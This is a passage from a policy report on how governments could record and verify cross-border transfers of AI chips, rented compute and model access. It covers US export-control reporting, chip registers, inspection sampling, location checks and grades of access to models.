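### Customer checks and the 12 million TPP threshold

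Suppliers also need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere outside the United States if they know that it provides or will provide restricted companies with more than 12 million TPP. Under US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains.

To find out who owns a data centre's customers, a chip seller has to obtain evidence of the data centre's know-your-customer checks. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, and the seller has to resolve the doubt before shipping. The presumption applies even if the data centre has a good reason for keeping its customer list private, such as a confidentiality clause.

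The checks also cover the companies for which the data centre's customers train models. According to Holland & Knight, the licence requirement can apply when a customer merely supplies models to a Chinese company, if the exporter has reason to know about it. A seller would therefore have to ask what work its customers do for other companies and who owns those companies.

BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that work as a single pool, even if they are linked only digitally. It is less clear whose use counts towards the 12 million TPP threshold. Suppose a data centre in Bangkok rents 5 million TPP to each of three unrelated Chinese companies. Katten advise operators to compare the threshold with the compute allocated to each customer group, which here is 5 million, well below it. WilmerHale describe BIS as counting all the covered companies' access together, which would come to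 15 million. BIS's introduction to the rule refers to "companies" in one passage and "an entity" in another, so operators acting in good faith could reach different conclusions about identical contracts.

The threshold is low by earlier standards. In May 2025, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres of more than 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt site could run as many as 14,000 H100s if all its power went to the chips, which is about 19 times the new threshold. However, the new threshold counts only the compute that restricted companies can use, rather than the whole site's capacity, so a huge data centre with no such customers stays below it.

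Most of the information from these checks never reaches BIS. Sellers keep the records in case the agency asks for them, so the best evidence of who uses exported chips will be held by hundreds of private companies, each with its own format. BIS will see more when somebody applies for a licence. Data centres that were already serving restricted companies above the threshold must obtain one within 90 days, although WilmerHale point out that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift.

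### The filing for recommender systems

The closest thing to an official record of rented compute is the information that suppliers must give BIS under a licence exemption. The exemption covers recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to rank the products or posts that each user sees, because BIS does not consider these systems a comparable security threat. A supplier therefore needs no licence to serve a data centre that rents large amounts of compute to a Chinese retailer for this purpose, but it must tell BIS who the customer is, how much TPP the customer gets and what checks the supplier made.

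These facts describe how chips are used and identify the user. A register of remote compute would need the same facts, along with the dates and hours of use. BIS has set up a web page for the filings, though its *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* warns that the instructions may change.

The exemption applies only if the computing is used exclusively for recommendations. If the retailer also used the chips to write product descriptions, it would lose the exemption, since the definition excludes any system that generates new content. A supplier can't easily tell from outside whether a retailer is doing this. Relying on the exemption for long may also be unsafe, because Katten notes a passage in BIS's introduction that seems to contradict it. Under that passage, operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days but then need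 a licence.

### The Emirati and Saudi agreements

Summaries of the November rule differ on whether the United Arab Emirates has a new licence requirement. BIS names five countries that do, and the Emirates is not among them. Holland & Knight adds it as a sixth, with an exception for deals that involve only certain preapproved entities.

The most likely explanation is that the Emirati requirement is an old one. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) shows that BIS extended some chip restrictions to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia in October 2023. The new rule restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries. The exception may date from July 2026, when the Commerce Department announced it was easing export controls for the Emirates.

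The approvals for large Gulf buyers require the recipient to report, which the monthly reports do not. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42, in the Emirates, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, but the department did not specify in its announcement what they would report or how often.

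Even the size of the approvals is ambiguous. NVIDIA sells the GB300 as a module with two GPUs, so 35,000 GB300s could mean 1.9 billion TPP if officials were counting GPUs, or 3.8 billion if they were counting modules. Publishing the total in TPP would have avoided this ambiguity.

If the American exporter also reports its deliveries, the US government can compare the two accounts of each sale. This would be a form of two-sided reporting, but both reports would go to the supplier's government. The Emirates could not use the arrangement to show anyone else that promised chips had not arrived, unless it published its own records.

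### Certifications for sales to China

The US government requires the most information about the chip sales it is most wary of. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January, replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales to China of the H200 and comparable or weaker chips. To qualify, the exporter must show that the sales won't leave American customers short of chips.

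EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* says that a company exporting chips to China must report how many units of that model it has shipped to commercial customers for use in the United States. It must also confirm that American orders won't be delayed and that the Chinese order won't use foundry capacity needed for American supply. The total processing performance of the exported chips must not exceed half that of the chips shipped to American customers. For example, a supplier that had delivered 400,000 H200s in the United States could send at most 200,000 to China.

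To apply this cap, BIS needs a figure for domestic sales of each chip model that someone wants to sell to China. This condition on Chinese sales has therefore given the agency a partial count of American supply, even though export rules otherwise barely cover chips that stay in the United States.

The independent laboratory must check the chips in the United States. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the laboratory can choose a representative sample from a batch and that no company from China or another restricted country may control it. Checking a sample can confirm that the chips are what the exporter claims, but not how many reach the buyer. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the United States before they can go to China. This creates US import and export records for chips that might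 otherwise have had neither.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires companies that make and package chips for other firms to assume that an advanced processor is meant for a data centre unless they can show otherwise. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), they can do so if the designer has approved or authorised status, or if the manufacturer verifies that the chip has few enough transistors. The November rule removes the transistor-count option for many designers from China and other countries of concern. These requirements produce information about who designs chips well before anyone knows who will use them.

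The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would add reporting requirements after delivery. Exporters would have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip was not at its declared location or that someone had tampered with it. The chips would also need a way to confirm their location.

### Reporting rules outside the United States

Malaysia may soon collect the importer's half of the record through planned disclosures by data centres. Its trade minister announced them in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required companies to give 30 days' notice before exporting or transhipping advanced American AI chips. With both sets of data, its officials could estimate how many chips had entered the country and stayed there. It is not yet clear whether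 the disclosures will cover chips already installed, or whether anyone outside the government will see them.

The European Union's reporting rules instead cover training. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model, or of learning that it will. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, that is roughly what 10,000 H100s perform in a month. Developers must also document their training compute and give the figures to the EU's AI Office on request. These reports show that a company used a large amount of compute, but not who supplied it. A developer that trained its model in Texas on a donor's chips could report the same figure as one that used its own cluster in Sweden.

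A separate EU law makes data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report their energy and water use every year. This could cover a site with about 700 H100s, close to the number that reaches the American TPP threshold. The reports are meant to save energy and don't include the number of chips, so a 20-megawatt site full of ordinary web servers would look bigger than a 10-megawatt AI cluster.

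China's nearest equivalent, the export registration that it proposed in October 2026, would send its reports to the Chinese authorities.

### Two American schemes that never took effect

The United States came close to collecting much broader data. In September 2024, BIS proposed that American companies report every quarter if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Owners of computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, would have reported too. The reports would also have covered who held the model weights and how the company protected them.

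A January 2024 proposal would have required American cloud firms to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It would have covered chips inside the United States, which the November 2026 rule does not. Both proposals relied on an executive order by President Biden, at least for their AI provisions. BIS and the Commerce Department had not finished either rule when Biden left office, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day.

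The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have placed wider controls on chip sales abroad. It gave about 18 close allies easy access to chips, while countries under arms embargoes remained largely shut out. Most other countries each got an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, and companies would have needed special status to buy more. A customer could also buy up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without using its country's allocation.

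To enforce these allocations, BIS would have had to keep a running total of the advanced compute going to well over a hundred countries, using one unit and one method. No government has published such a total. The rule's control on model weights would also have created licence records of some model transfers.

Companies would have had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule's changes from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allied governments, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The protests were about limits and compliance costs, and the rule tallied TPP only to enforce those limits. A country that resents a limit on its compute might still accept a count of it, but after the AI Diffusion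 Rule it would have reason to suspect that a limit would follow.

### What another government could learn

If BIS shared everything it will receive from now on, Malaysia could learn a good deal about new shipments. Suppliers must either get a licence to send advanced chips there or file monthly reports, so BIS should have some record of nearly every lawful shipment. Suppliers also have reason to be accurate, since a false statement to BIS is an offence. But a licence shows what BIS allowed, which may be more than the supplier delivered. Some arms exporters obscure this difference by reporting licences as deliveries.

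Germany would learn much less. It is not on the list of high-risk destinations, so a supplier can normally send 10,000 GPUs to a data centre in Frankfurt without a licence or a monthly report. The supplier would still have to check the data centre's customers, but if none of them raised concerns, BIS might never receive the details. Because the reports focus on destinations the United States considers high-risk, a total based on them would make Malaysia appear to have more compute than Germany even if it had less.

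The records also have gaps in time. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power through the cloud was outside its export rules, so it has no comparable record of earlier rentals. In the year after BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, some exporters believed they could ship chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries without a licence. BIS corrected them in May 2026, but NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that it was unclear how many chips exporters had already shipped.

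Gifts of compute are almost impossible to identify from the reports governments already require. An American foundation could pay for a Kenyan university to use 500 H100s for a year, a major gift by the standards of AI aid, and no American rule described here would normally require anyone to report it. If the foundation shipped the chips to Nairobi instead, any export record would look the same as one for a sale.

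Existing reporting requirements also leave out most model access. Since BIS removed the control on model weights, a developer can give a foreign ministry a closed model without the licence that the AI Diffusion Rule might have required. The November rule covers models only in limited cases, for example when a data centre's customer provides them to a Chinese company. A government that wanted to know which ministries had the weights of advanced models would have to ask the developers.

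Other governments have no right to see the American data. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such information from public disclosure unless its release is in the national interest. BIS could still publish yearly totals of TPP by country, perhaps after a delay. These totals would help a small state check its own import figures, but in a country with only one or two big buyers they might reveal a company's plans.

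Other states also cannot count on BIS to keep collecting the data, because its legal power over remote access is in doubt. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reported that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a wide margin in January 2026. The bill has not become law. If a court struck down part of the rule, the recommender filings could end. The next administration could also withdraw the rule, as the current one did with its predecessor's rule.

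Comparing American export reports with Malaysia's planned import disclosures would be the most promising use of the existing data. Suppose suppliers reported shipping 60,000 GPUs to Malaysia in a year and data centres there disclosed importing 52,000. Some of the other 8,000 might be in transit or in warehouses, where a shared reference number for each shipment would help to find them, and the rest might have gone to China.

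Sharing its figures would be risky for Malaysia, however. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export control system. It could treat a gap of 8,000 GPUs as evidence of such tolerance. Malaysian officials might therefore prefer to investigate alone, or to make the disclosure rules vague enough that no such gap appears.

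## Verifying reports about chips and compute

American suppliers and Malaysian data centres could report the same number of GPUs and both be wrong. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026, American authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers with more than $300 million worth of GPUs to China using documents for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore. A register therefore needs some evidence that the reporting parties don't control.

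Verifiers need evidence to answer four questions: did the chips arrive, are they still there, who uses them, and how much computing did the recipient get? Each question needs its own methods. For instance, a visitor who counts racks can confirm a delivery but can't see who has logged in from another country.

Two long studies cover most of the verification methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how long each method would take to prepare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not had formal peer review, arranges the methods in six layers. Both studies assume that a powerful state may spend heavily to deceive the others. Anyone falsifying entries in a register of ordinary sales and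 gifts would usually have fewer resources, so simpler checks could be enough.

### Did the chips arrive?

The obvious starting point is a list of chip serial numbers, like the registry that Belfield proposes. The chip maker enters each chip when it leaves the factory. Every later holder, such as a server maker, distributor or data centre, confirms receipt and is then listed as the holder. The data centre adds the site where it installed the chip. The list also records any repair or replacement, and when a chip is scrapped, its entry is closed with evidence of destruction.

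Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up such a register in under a year. Listing new chips should be fairly easy, since fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced ones.

Serial numbers are more informative than totals because they allow each chip to be accounted for individually. Suppose a maker lists 100,000 chips, holders confirm 96,000 and scrapyards account for 1,000. The other 3,000 need explaining, and the list shows who last had each of them. It also exposes an error if two data centres claim the same chip. But the last entry for a chip still relies on its holder's report, so someone has to check in person that the chip is there.

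An inspector doesn't have to check every chip. Suppose a data centre has declared 10,000 chips and 5% of them are missing. Each chip that the inspector picks at random has a 95% chance of being there. The chance that 59 chips picked in this way are all there is:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05

If 5% of the reported chips are missing, an inspector who checks 59 at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The same 59 checks would be enough for a site with 100,000 chips, because the chance depends on the share that is missing. To detect a 1% shortfall with the same confidence, the inspector would need to check 299 chips. A sample of 59 would miss a shortfall that small more often than not.

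At a very large site, even 5% of the chips may be too many to overlook. For example, 5% of the 27,500 Rubins planned for Japan would be 1,375 chips, but 86 are enough to reach the American licensing threshold for remote access. An inspector who wanted a 95% chance of noticing that 86 were missing would have to check about 940. A register should therefore base its sample sizes on the amount of missing compute that would matter, rather than use the same percentage everywhere.

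The calculation also assumes that the inspector chooses which chips to check, after the operator has submitted its list. The sample must be spread across the building, because checking 59 chips from one 72-GPU rack would reveal little about the other racks. A random sample of 59 from the Japanese site would usually involve more than 50 racks. A missing chip may be away for repair, so the inspector should check the repair records and take a larger sample before accusing anyone.

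Inspections can use existing technology but require the host's permission, and Scher and Thiergart expect access for foreign inspectors to be the main difficulty. Video calls would be cheaper and less intrusive, but Avellar warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that they are easier to stage than visits. NVIDIA said on 30 November 2026 that it would check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Those checks could verify customers' reports, but someone other than NVIDIA would have to verify the company's own sales reports independently.

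### Are they still there?

An inspection is good evidence of where chips are on the day of the visit, but they can be moved afterwards, and smugglers often rely on this. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, explains in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smuggling usually begins with a legal import into a third country such as Malaysia, and a shell company there then sends the chips to China. He says shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

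Cameras and guarded exits could cover the time between visits. A less intrusive option is to check a chip's location by measuring how long it takes to answer a signal. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message and records the delay before the reply. The chip proves its identity by signing the reply with a digital key that only it holds. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after one millisecond, the signal has travelled at most 300 km there and back, so the chip is within 150 km of the server. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, so the real distance is probably under 100 km.

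Suppose a chip in Johor answers a server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 750 km of the server. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 km away, so the test rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland. It can't show whether the chip is in Johor or across the strait in Singapore, which would matter to a register that records the host country. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because networks are often slow for reasons unrelated to distance. Several landmark servers in different places can narrow the area.

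IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes signal checks as harder to falsify than satellite positioning, though less precise. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, and would be more useful alongside a central chip register. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that signal checks are more cost-effective than physical inspections, but that the best system would include a small number of inspections as well. Inspections would help because a chip that is switched off can't respond to signals, and Avellar points out that signal checks provide little information during shipping and storage.

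Estimates of preparation time differ widely. IAPS thinks a software system is feasible in the near future, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* suggests that a firmware update would be enough. Scher and Thiergart allow two to four years because they assume the opponent is a government laboratory, which would require much stronger protection for the chip's secret key. Both estimates can be right, but the shorter one is closer to what a register of commercial transfers needs.

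NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in December 2025 and generally available since May 2026, estimates where GPUs are and reports on their condition. In November 2026, NVIDIA reportedly began requiring cloud firms in Southeast Asia to use the software if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). At the end of the month, NVIDIA extended the requirement to some other foreign firms that specialise in renting out AI compute.

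The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of the millions of AI chips in use. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs judged the original version unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline to install it. The new requirement only partly answers that criticism. NVIDIA has announced no penalties for firms that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and no start date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

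The Chip Security Act would make location checks compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, but in early December it had still not become law, and some lawmakers wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that companies could comply through inspections, signals or sworn statements. But a sworn statement is itself a report, so a company that chose this option would provide no verification.

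The American chip industry's association called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that they could comply. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA has not confirmed his account. The software now on sale suggests that he is right about the basic technology, though it has not shown that the checks would withstand a determined smuggler.

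### Who uses them?

A location check can't identify a remote user. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, concludes from this that location data is worth little for security. That goes too far, because a chip in the wrong country is a problem no matter who uses it.

The best evidence on users is in the files that cloud firms keep on their customers, which include contracts, proof of ownership, payments, account names and the hours each customer used. American rules already require chip sellers to obtain evidence of know-your-customer checks like these. But cloud firms write these files themselves, so the files count as verification only when someone compares them with records that others hold. Company registries can confirm who owns a customer, banks can confirm who paid, and the customer can file its own report.

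An auditor can also compare the chip-hours a data centre bills with the chip-hours it could supply. A data centre with 2,000 chips can sell 1.44 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If its bills to Malaysian banks cover only 900,000, the other 540,000 were either idle or went to customers missing from the list. Electricity meter readings would help to show which. Auditors could sample customer files as inspectors sample chips, but they should check every large account, since one big customer may matter more than 59 small ones.

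Outsiders can find out a lot without any of these files. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit, traced restricted chips to China through trade data, company records and Chinese government documents. It also mapped the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that it linked to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases. Megaspeed is under investigation for suspected diversion and denies any wrongdoing. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended his company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that NVIDIA had counted every GPU there. Even if that count was correct, it would not show who was using the GPUs.

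Published models can also provide evidence of which chips trained them. Before training begins, software fills a model with pseudo-random numbers, in a pattern that depends partly on how many computing blocks the GPU has. An H100 has 132, while versions of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. In November 2026 the researcher Will Depue found that traces of this pattern survive training, and that the traces in six models from four Chinese companies matched Blackwell chips. Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* reports that his method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

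Identifying the chips that generated a model's starting values could expose a developer that falsely reported using only older chips. The method works only when the model's weights are public, and the chips it identifies may not have done all the training. As Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* stresses, it also doesn't reveal where the chips were or how the developer got access to them. A Chinese company could have rented them abroad.

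### How much computing did the recipient get?

The electricity that chips use limits how long they can have run at full power. The 1,000 H100s that the cloud firm lent to a ministry for 30 days could draw at most 504 megawatt-hours. If a meter on those servers recorded 200 megawatt-hours, the chips can't have run at full power for more than about 286,000 of the promised 720,000 chip-hours. The ministry may have had few jobs to run, or the firm may have switched the servers off. The meter reading could be the same in either case, so the register would also need a log of when the service was available.

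Satellite images can confirm that a promised data centre exists and has a power supply. According to Scher and Thiergart, they are unlikely to show whether it contains AI chips or ordinary servers, and it may even be hard to tell a data centre from other industrial buildings. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. The images could help somewhat in checking a donor's promise to build a national computing centre, but they could not verify a gift of cloud credits.

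The most direct evidence would be a total of working hours that each chip records and signs with its secret key. The ministry could check the signature to confirm that nobody had altered the total afterwards. It would still need the serial-number list to confirm that it had received a record from every chip.

It is unclear whether NVIDIA's chips can sign their own usage readings yet. NVIDIA's software records how busy each GPU is, how much memory bandwidth it uses and how much power it draws. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) says that a certificate built into the chip signs these readings, but TecnoAndroid describes signed proof only of the hardware's authenticity and configuration. If TecnoAndroid is right, the system can prove that a server contains real Blackwell chips, but the hours of use still come from software on the customer's machines. Until an independent test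 settles the point, a register should list those hours as reported, not verified.

Checking what the chips computed is harder still. In one proposal that both studies discuss, the operator keeps a log of its jobs, and a verifier repeats some of them in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match and the logged jobs account for nearly all the available chip-hours, little capacity remains for secret work. The verifier would need access to the operator's code, which may be among the operator's most valuable secrets, and the trusted data centres don't exist. A register doesn't need this check if its only purpose is to confirm whether a ministry received its 720,000 hours.

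### Six layers and flexible guarantees

Baker and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews to identify six layers of verification that would still work if others failed. One is security features inside the chips. Two more use devices outside the chips, with taps on the cables between them and sensors that measure things like power. The other three rely on protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

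The human layers could start with relatively little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical layers would be more exact. Some chip security features are already common because cloud customers want them for their own protection. The cable taps and sensors would need design, testing and production. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could get around all three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

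Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) are a more ambitious idea. In the version closest to use, engineers put a small secure processor next to an AI chip and seal both in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could report the AI chip's location, record its activity or limit which other chips it can work with. An international body could later change the processor's rules without replacing the hardware. Workers could add the case to existing chips but would need physical access to each one. Rival states would also have to trust that nobody had hidden a weakness in the design.

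The last column of the table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates, which date from November 2024.

| Method | State in late 2026 | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of owners and locations | Proposal | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors who identify and count chips | NVIDIA plans its own site checks | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of what enters and leaves a site | Used in arms control | Under 2 years |
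| Location by signal delay | On sale, but not proven against a state | 2–4 years |
| FlexHEG beside the chip | Early research | 2–3 years, including production |
| FlexHEG inside the chip | Early research | 3–5 years |

A FlexHEG could stop a chip from working as well as report on it, which is more than a register requires. It may become harder to keep reporting separate from control. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before it could connect.

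### Objections and replies

Fear of hidden controls is already a diplomatic problem. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned NVIDIA about whether location features could give the United States a way into secure systems. NVIDIA denies this, saying that customers install the software themselves and can read its source code, and that the company cannot disable a GPU. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page campaigning for the bill, claims that the Act forbids kill switches. But the clause it quotes says only that the Act "may not be construed as requiring" them, which is weaker than a ban.

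Hoefer also argues that smugglers could fake or disable location signals, while honest firms would bear the cost of compliance and false alarms. Some smugglers probably could. Supporters of location checks reply that imperfect checks still give early warning, which seems right. If a chip stops responding, inspectors have a reason to visit, even though that alone proves nothing. It is dangerous to treat even a good signal as final proof, especially when the suspect is a government.

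Secrecy is a harder problem, because records of power and activity could reveal when a developer is training a new model, and a list of sites could help an attacker. Engineers can reduce what the checks disclose. A signal check needs to show only a chip's general area, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which machines confirm that they are still together without revealing where they are. Supporters of the American bill also say that location data would stay with companies.

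This last assurance is less comforting outside the United States, because Fleet Intelligence sends its readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. A foreign ministry would have to trust an American company with data on its computers, and would depend on that company to verify deliveries from American suppliers. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says built-in monitoring could push buyers towards other suppliers. If it does, the checks won't cover the chips those buyers use.

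Older chips can still be checked. Researchers have demonstrated signal checks on the H100, which already has a secret key, although NVIDIA's signed proof of authenticity covers only Blackwell and Rubin. Chips that can't sign anything can go on a serial-number list, and inspectors can count them. Finding older chips is harder, because millions were already in use in 2024 and Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of where they were. A register that opened in 2027 would have to start with declarations from chip owners, and it would miss some chips.

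None of the checks on declared chips would reveal a data centre that nobody had declared. Scher and Thiergart doubt that searching for hidden buildings would work well, except perhaps for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. They prefer to track chips from the factory, so that a secret site shows up as a gap in the list. This is convincing for new chips from cooperating factories, but it fails for older chips that were never listed and for chips from any country that keeps its factories out of the system. For those chips, a register would have to depend on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and investigators like those at C4ADS.

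## Recording access to AI models

A ministry that uses a foreign model over the internet neither owns nor rents chips, so inspecting data centres would not reveal what it had received. To record this kind of access, a register has to describe what the recipient can do with the model, how long the access lasts, and who can end it.

### Grades of access

Researchers who test models usually classify access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Most outside evaluators have black-box access, which lets them only send questions and read the answers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The meaning of "grey-box" is less settled. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use it to mean a limited view of the model's internal calculations. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026),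 a paper on investigating AI incidents, a grey-box investigator has logs and prompts but cannot see inside the model. A register would do better to grade access by what the recipient can do than by these labels.

| Grade | What the recipient can do | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Public queries | Ask questions through an application or API, within the usual limits | Yes, by closing the account |
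| Reserved capacity | Ask many more, at a guaranteed rate | Yes, though the contract may require notice or a refund |
| Fewer safeguards | Get answers that the public version refuses to give | Yes, but the recipient keeps the answers |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on its own data | Yes, if the new version stays on the developer's servers |
| Inspection of internals | Read or alter the model's calculations as it works | Yes, but the recipient keeps what it has learned |
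| Weights on the recipient's premises | Run, copy and change the model without the developer | Not reliably, because a hidden copy would still work |

Two AI products can differ only in their safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, sells Fable 5 to the public and supplies Mythos 5 to selected users. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted. A register that recorded only the underlying model would not distinguish between them.

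Charnock and colleagues warn that testers who see the probabilities a model gives to each possible next word may be able to work out its size and design. With deeper access, they might recover some of the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes a safer arrangement called "de facto white-box" access, in which testers can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights, so the developer can end the access whenever it chooses.

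Some recipients will need more than one grade. For example, a testing institute might get a model with no safeguards but a small quota, while a civil service might get a large quota with every safeguard in place. Openly published weights don't need a grade, because they go on the separate list of releases.

### The fields, and three cases

An entry needs the names of the parties and the eight fields in the table below. The table covers Google DeepMind's agreement to let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, test its models, Anthropic's supply of Mythos 5 to approved users, and OpenAI's plan to bring its models to British civil servants. The Google DeepMind and OpenAI columns are based on the parties' own memoranda, and the Mythos column is based on Anthropic's statement and press reports.

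| Field | Google DeepMind and AISI | Mythos 5 | OpenAI and the civil service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Not given | Mythos 5 | Not given |
| Grade | "Priority technical access", undefined | Fewer safeguards | Not given |
| Permitted users and purposes | AISI, for safety and security research | Selected cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers | Civil servants, to work more efficiently |
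| Quota | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Safeguards | Not given | Some lifted | Not given |
| Duration | 36 months for the agreement, none for any model | Not given | Not given |
| Right of withdrawal | Not given; agreement not binding | Not given, but the US government forced a suspension | Not given; agreement not binding |
| Given in return | Joint research and information | Not given | Not given |

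The version field has to identify an exact build. Charnock and colleagues note that a model can change enough in the 20 working days before release that the public version differs from the one tested. The safeguards field should also record what the developer disclosed about the safeguards. The AI Security Institute credits Anthropic and OpenAI with sharing non-public tools and safeguard details for its tests, which a record of queries alone would omit.

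### Testing agreements

In the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, which Britain's technology department (DSIT) published in December 2025, Google DeepMind promises the AI Security Institute (AISI) priority access to "its frontier models" without naming any. In return, the company gets a research partner, and the two also agreed to share data and ideas and to publish jointly, according to AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. Under the memorandum, taking part gives Google DeepMind no advantage when it competes for government contracts.

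The 36 months are the term of the agreement and give little indication of how long AISI has with each model. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although under the European Union's code of practice at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. A register should therefore list the memorandum as a statement of intent and add a separate delivery entry, with version and dates, for each model AISI actually receives.

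In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements between CAISI, the US government's testing centre, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and staff from other agencies may take part in the evaluations. The announcement doesn't name the models, break the evaluations down by company, or give any quotas or end dates.

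Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. One published time limit comes from an executive order by President Trump, which calls for a voluntary framework in which the government could have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to trusted partners, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised the framework in August 2026 but had not published it in September. By November the centre, now renamed, had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

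Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since the name of an unreleased model can reveal a company's plans. A register could keep the version confidential until release and publish it afterwards.

### A cyber-capable model for selected users

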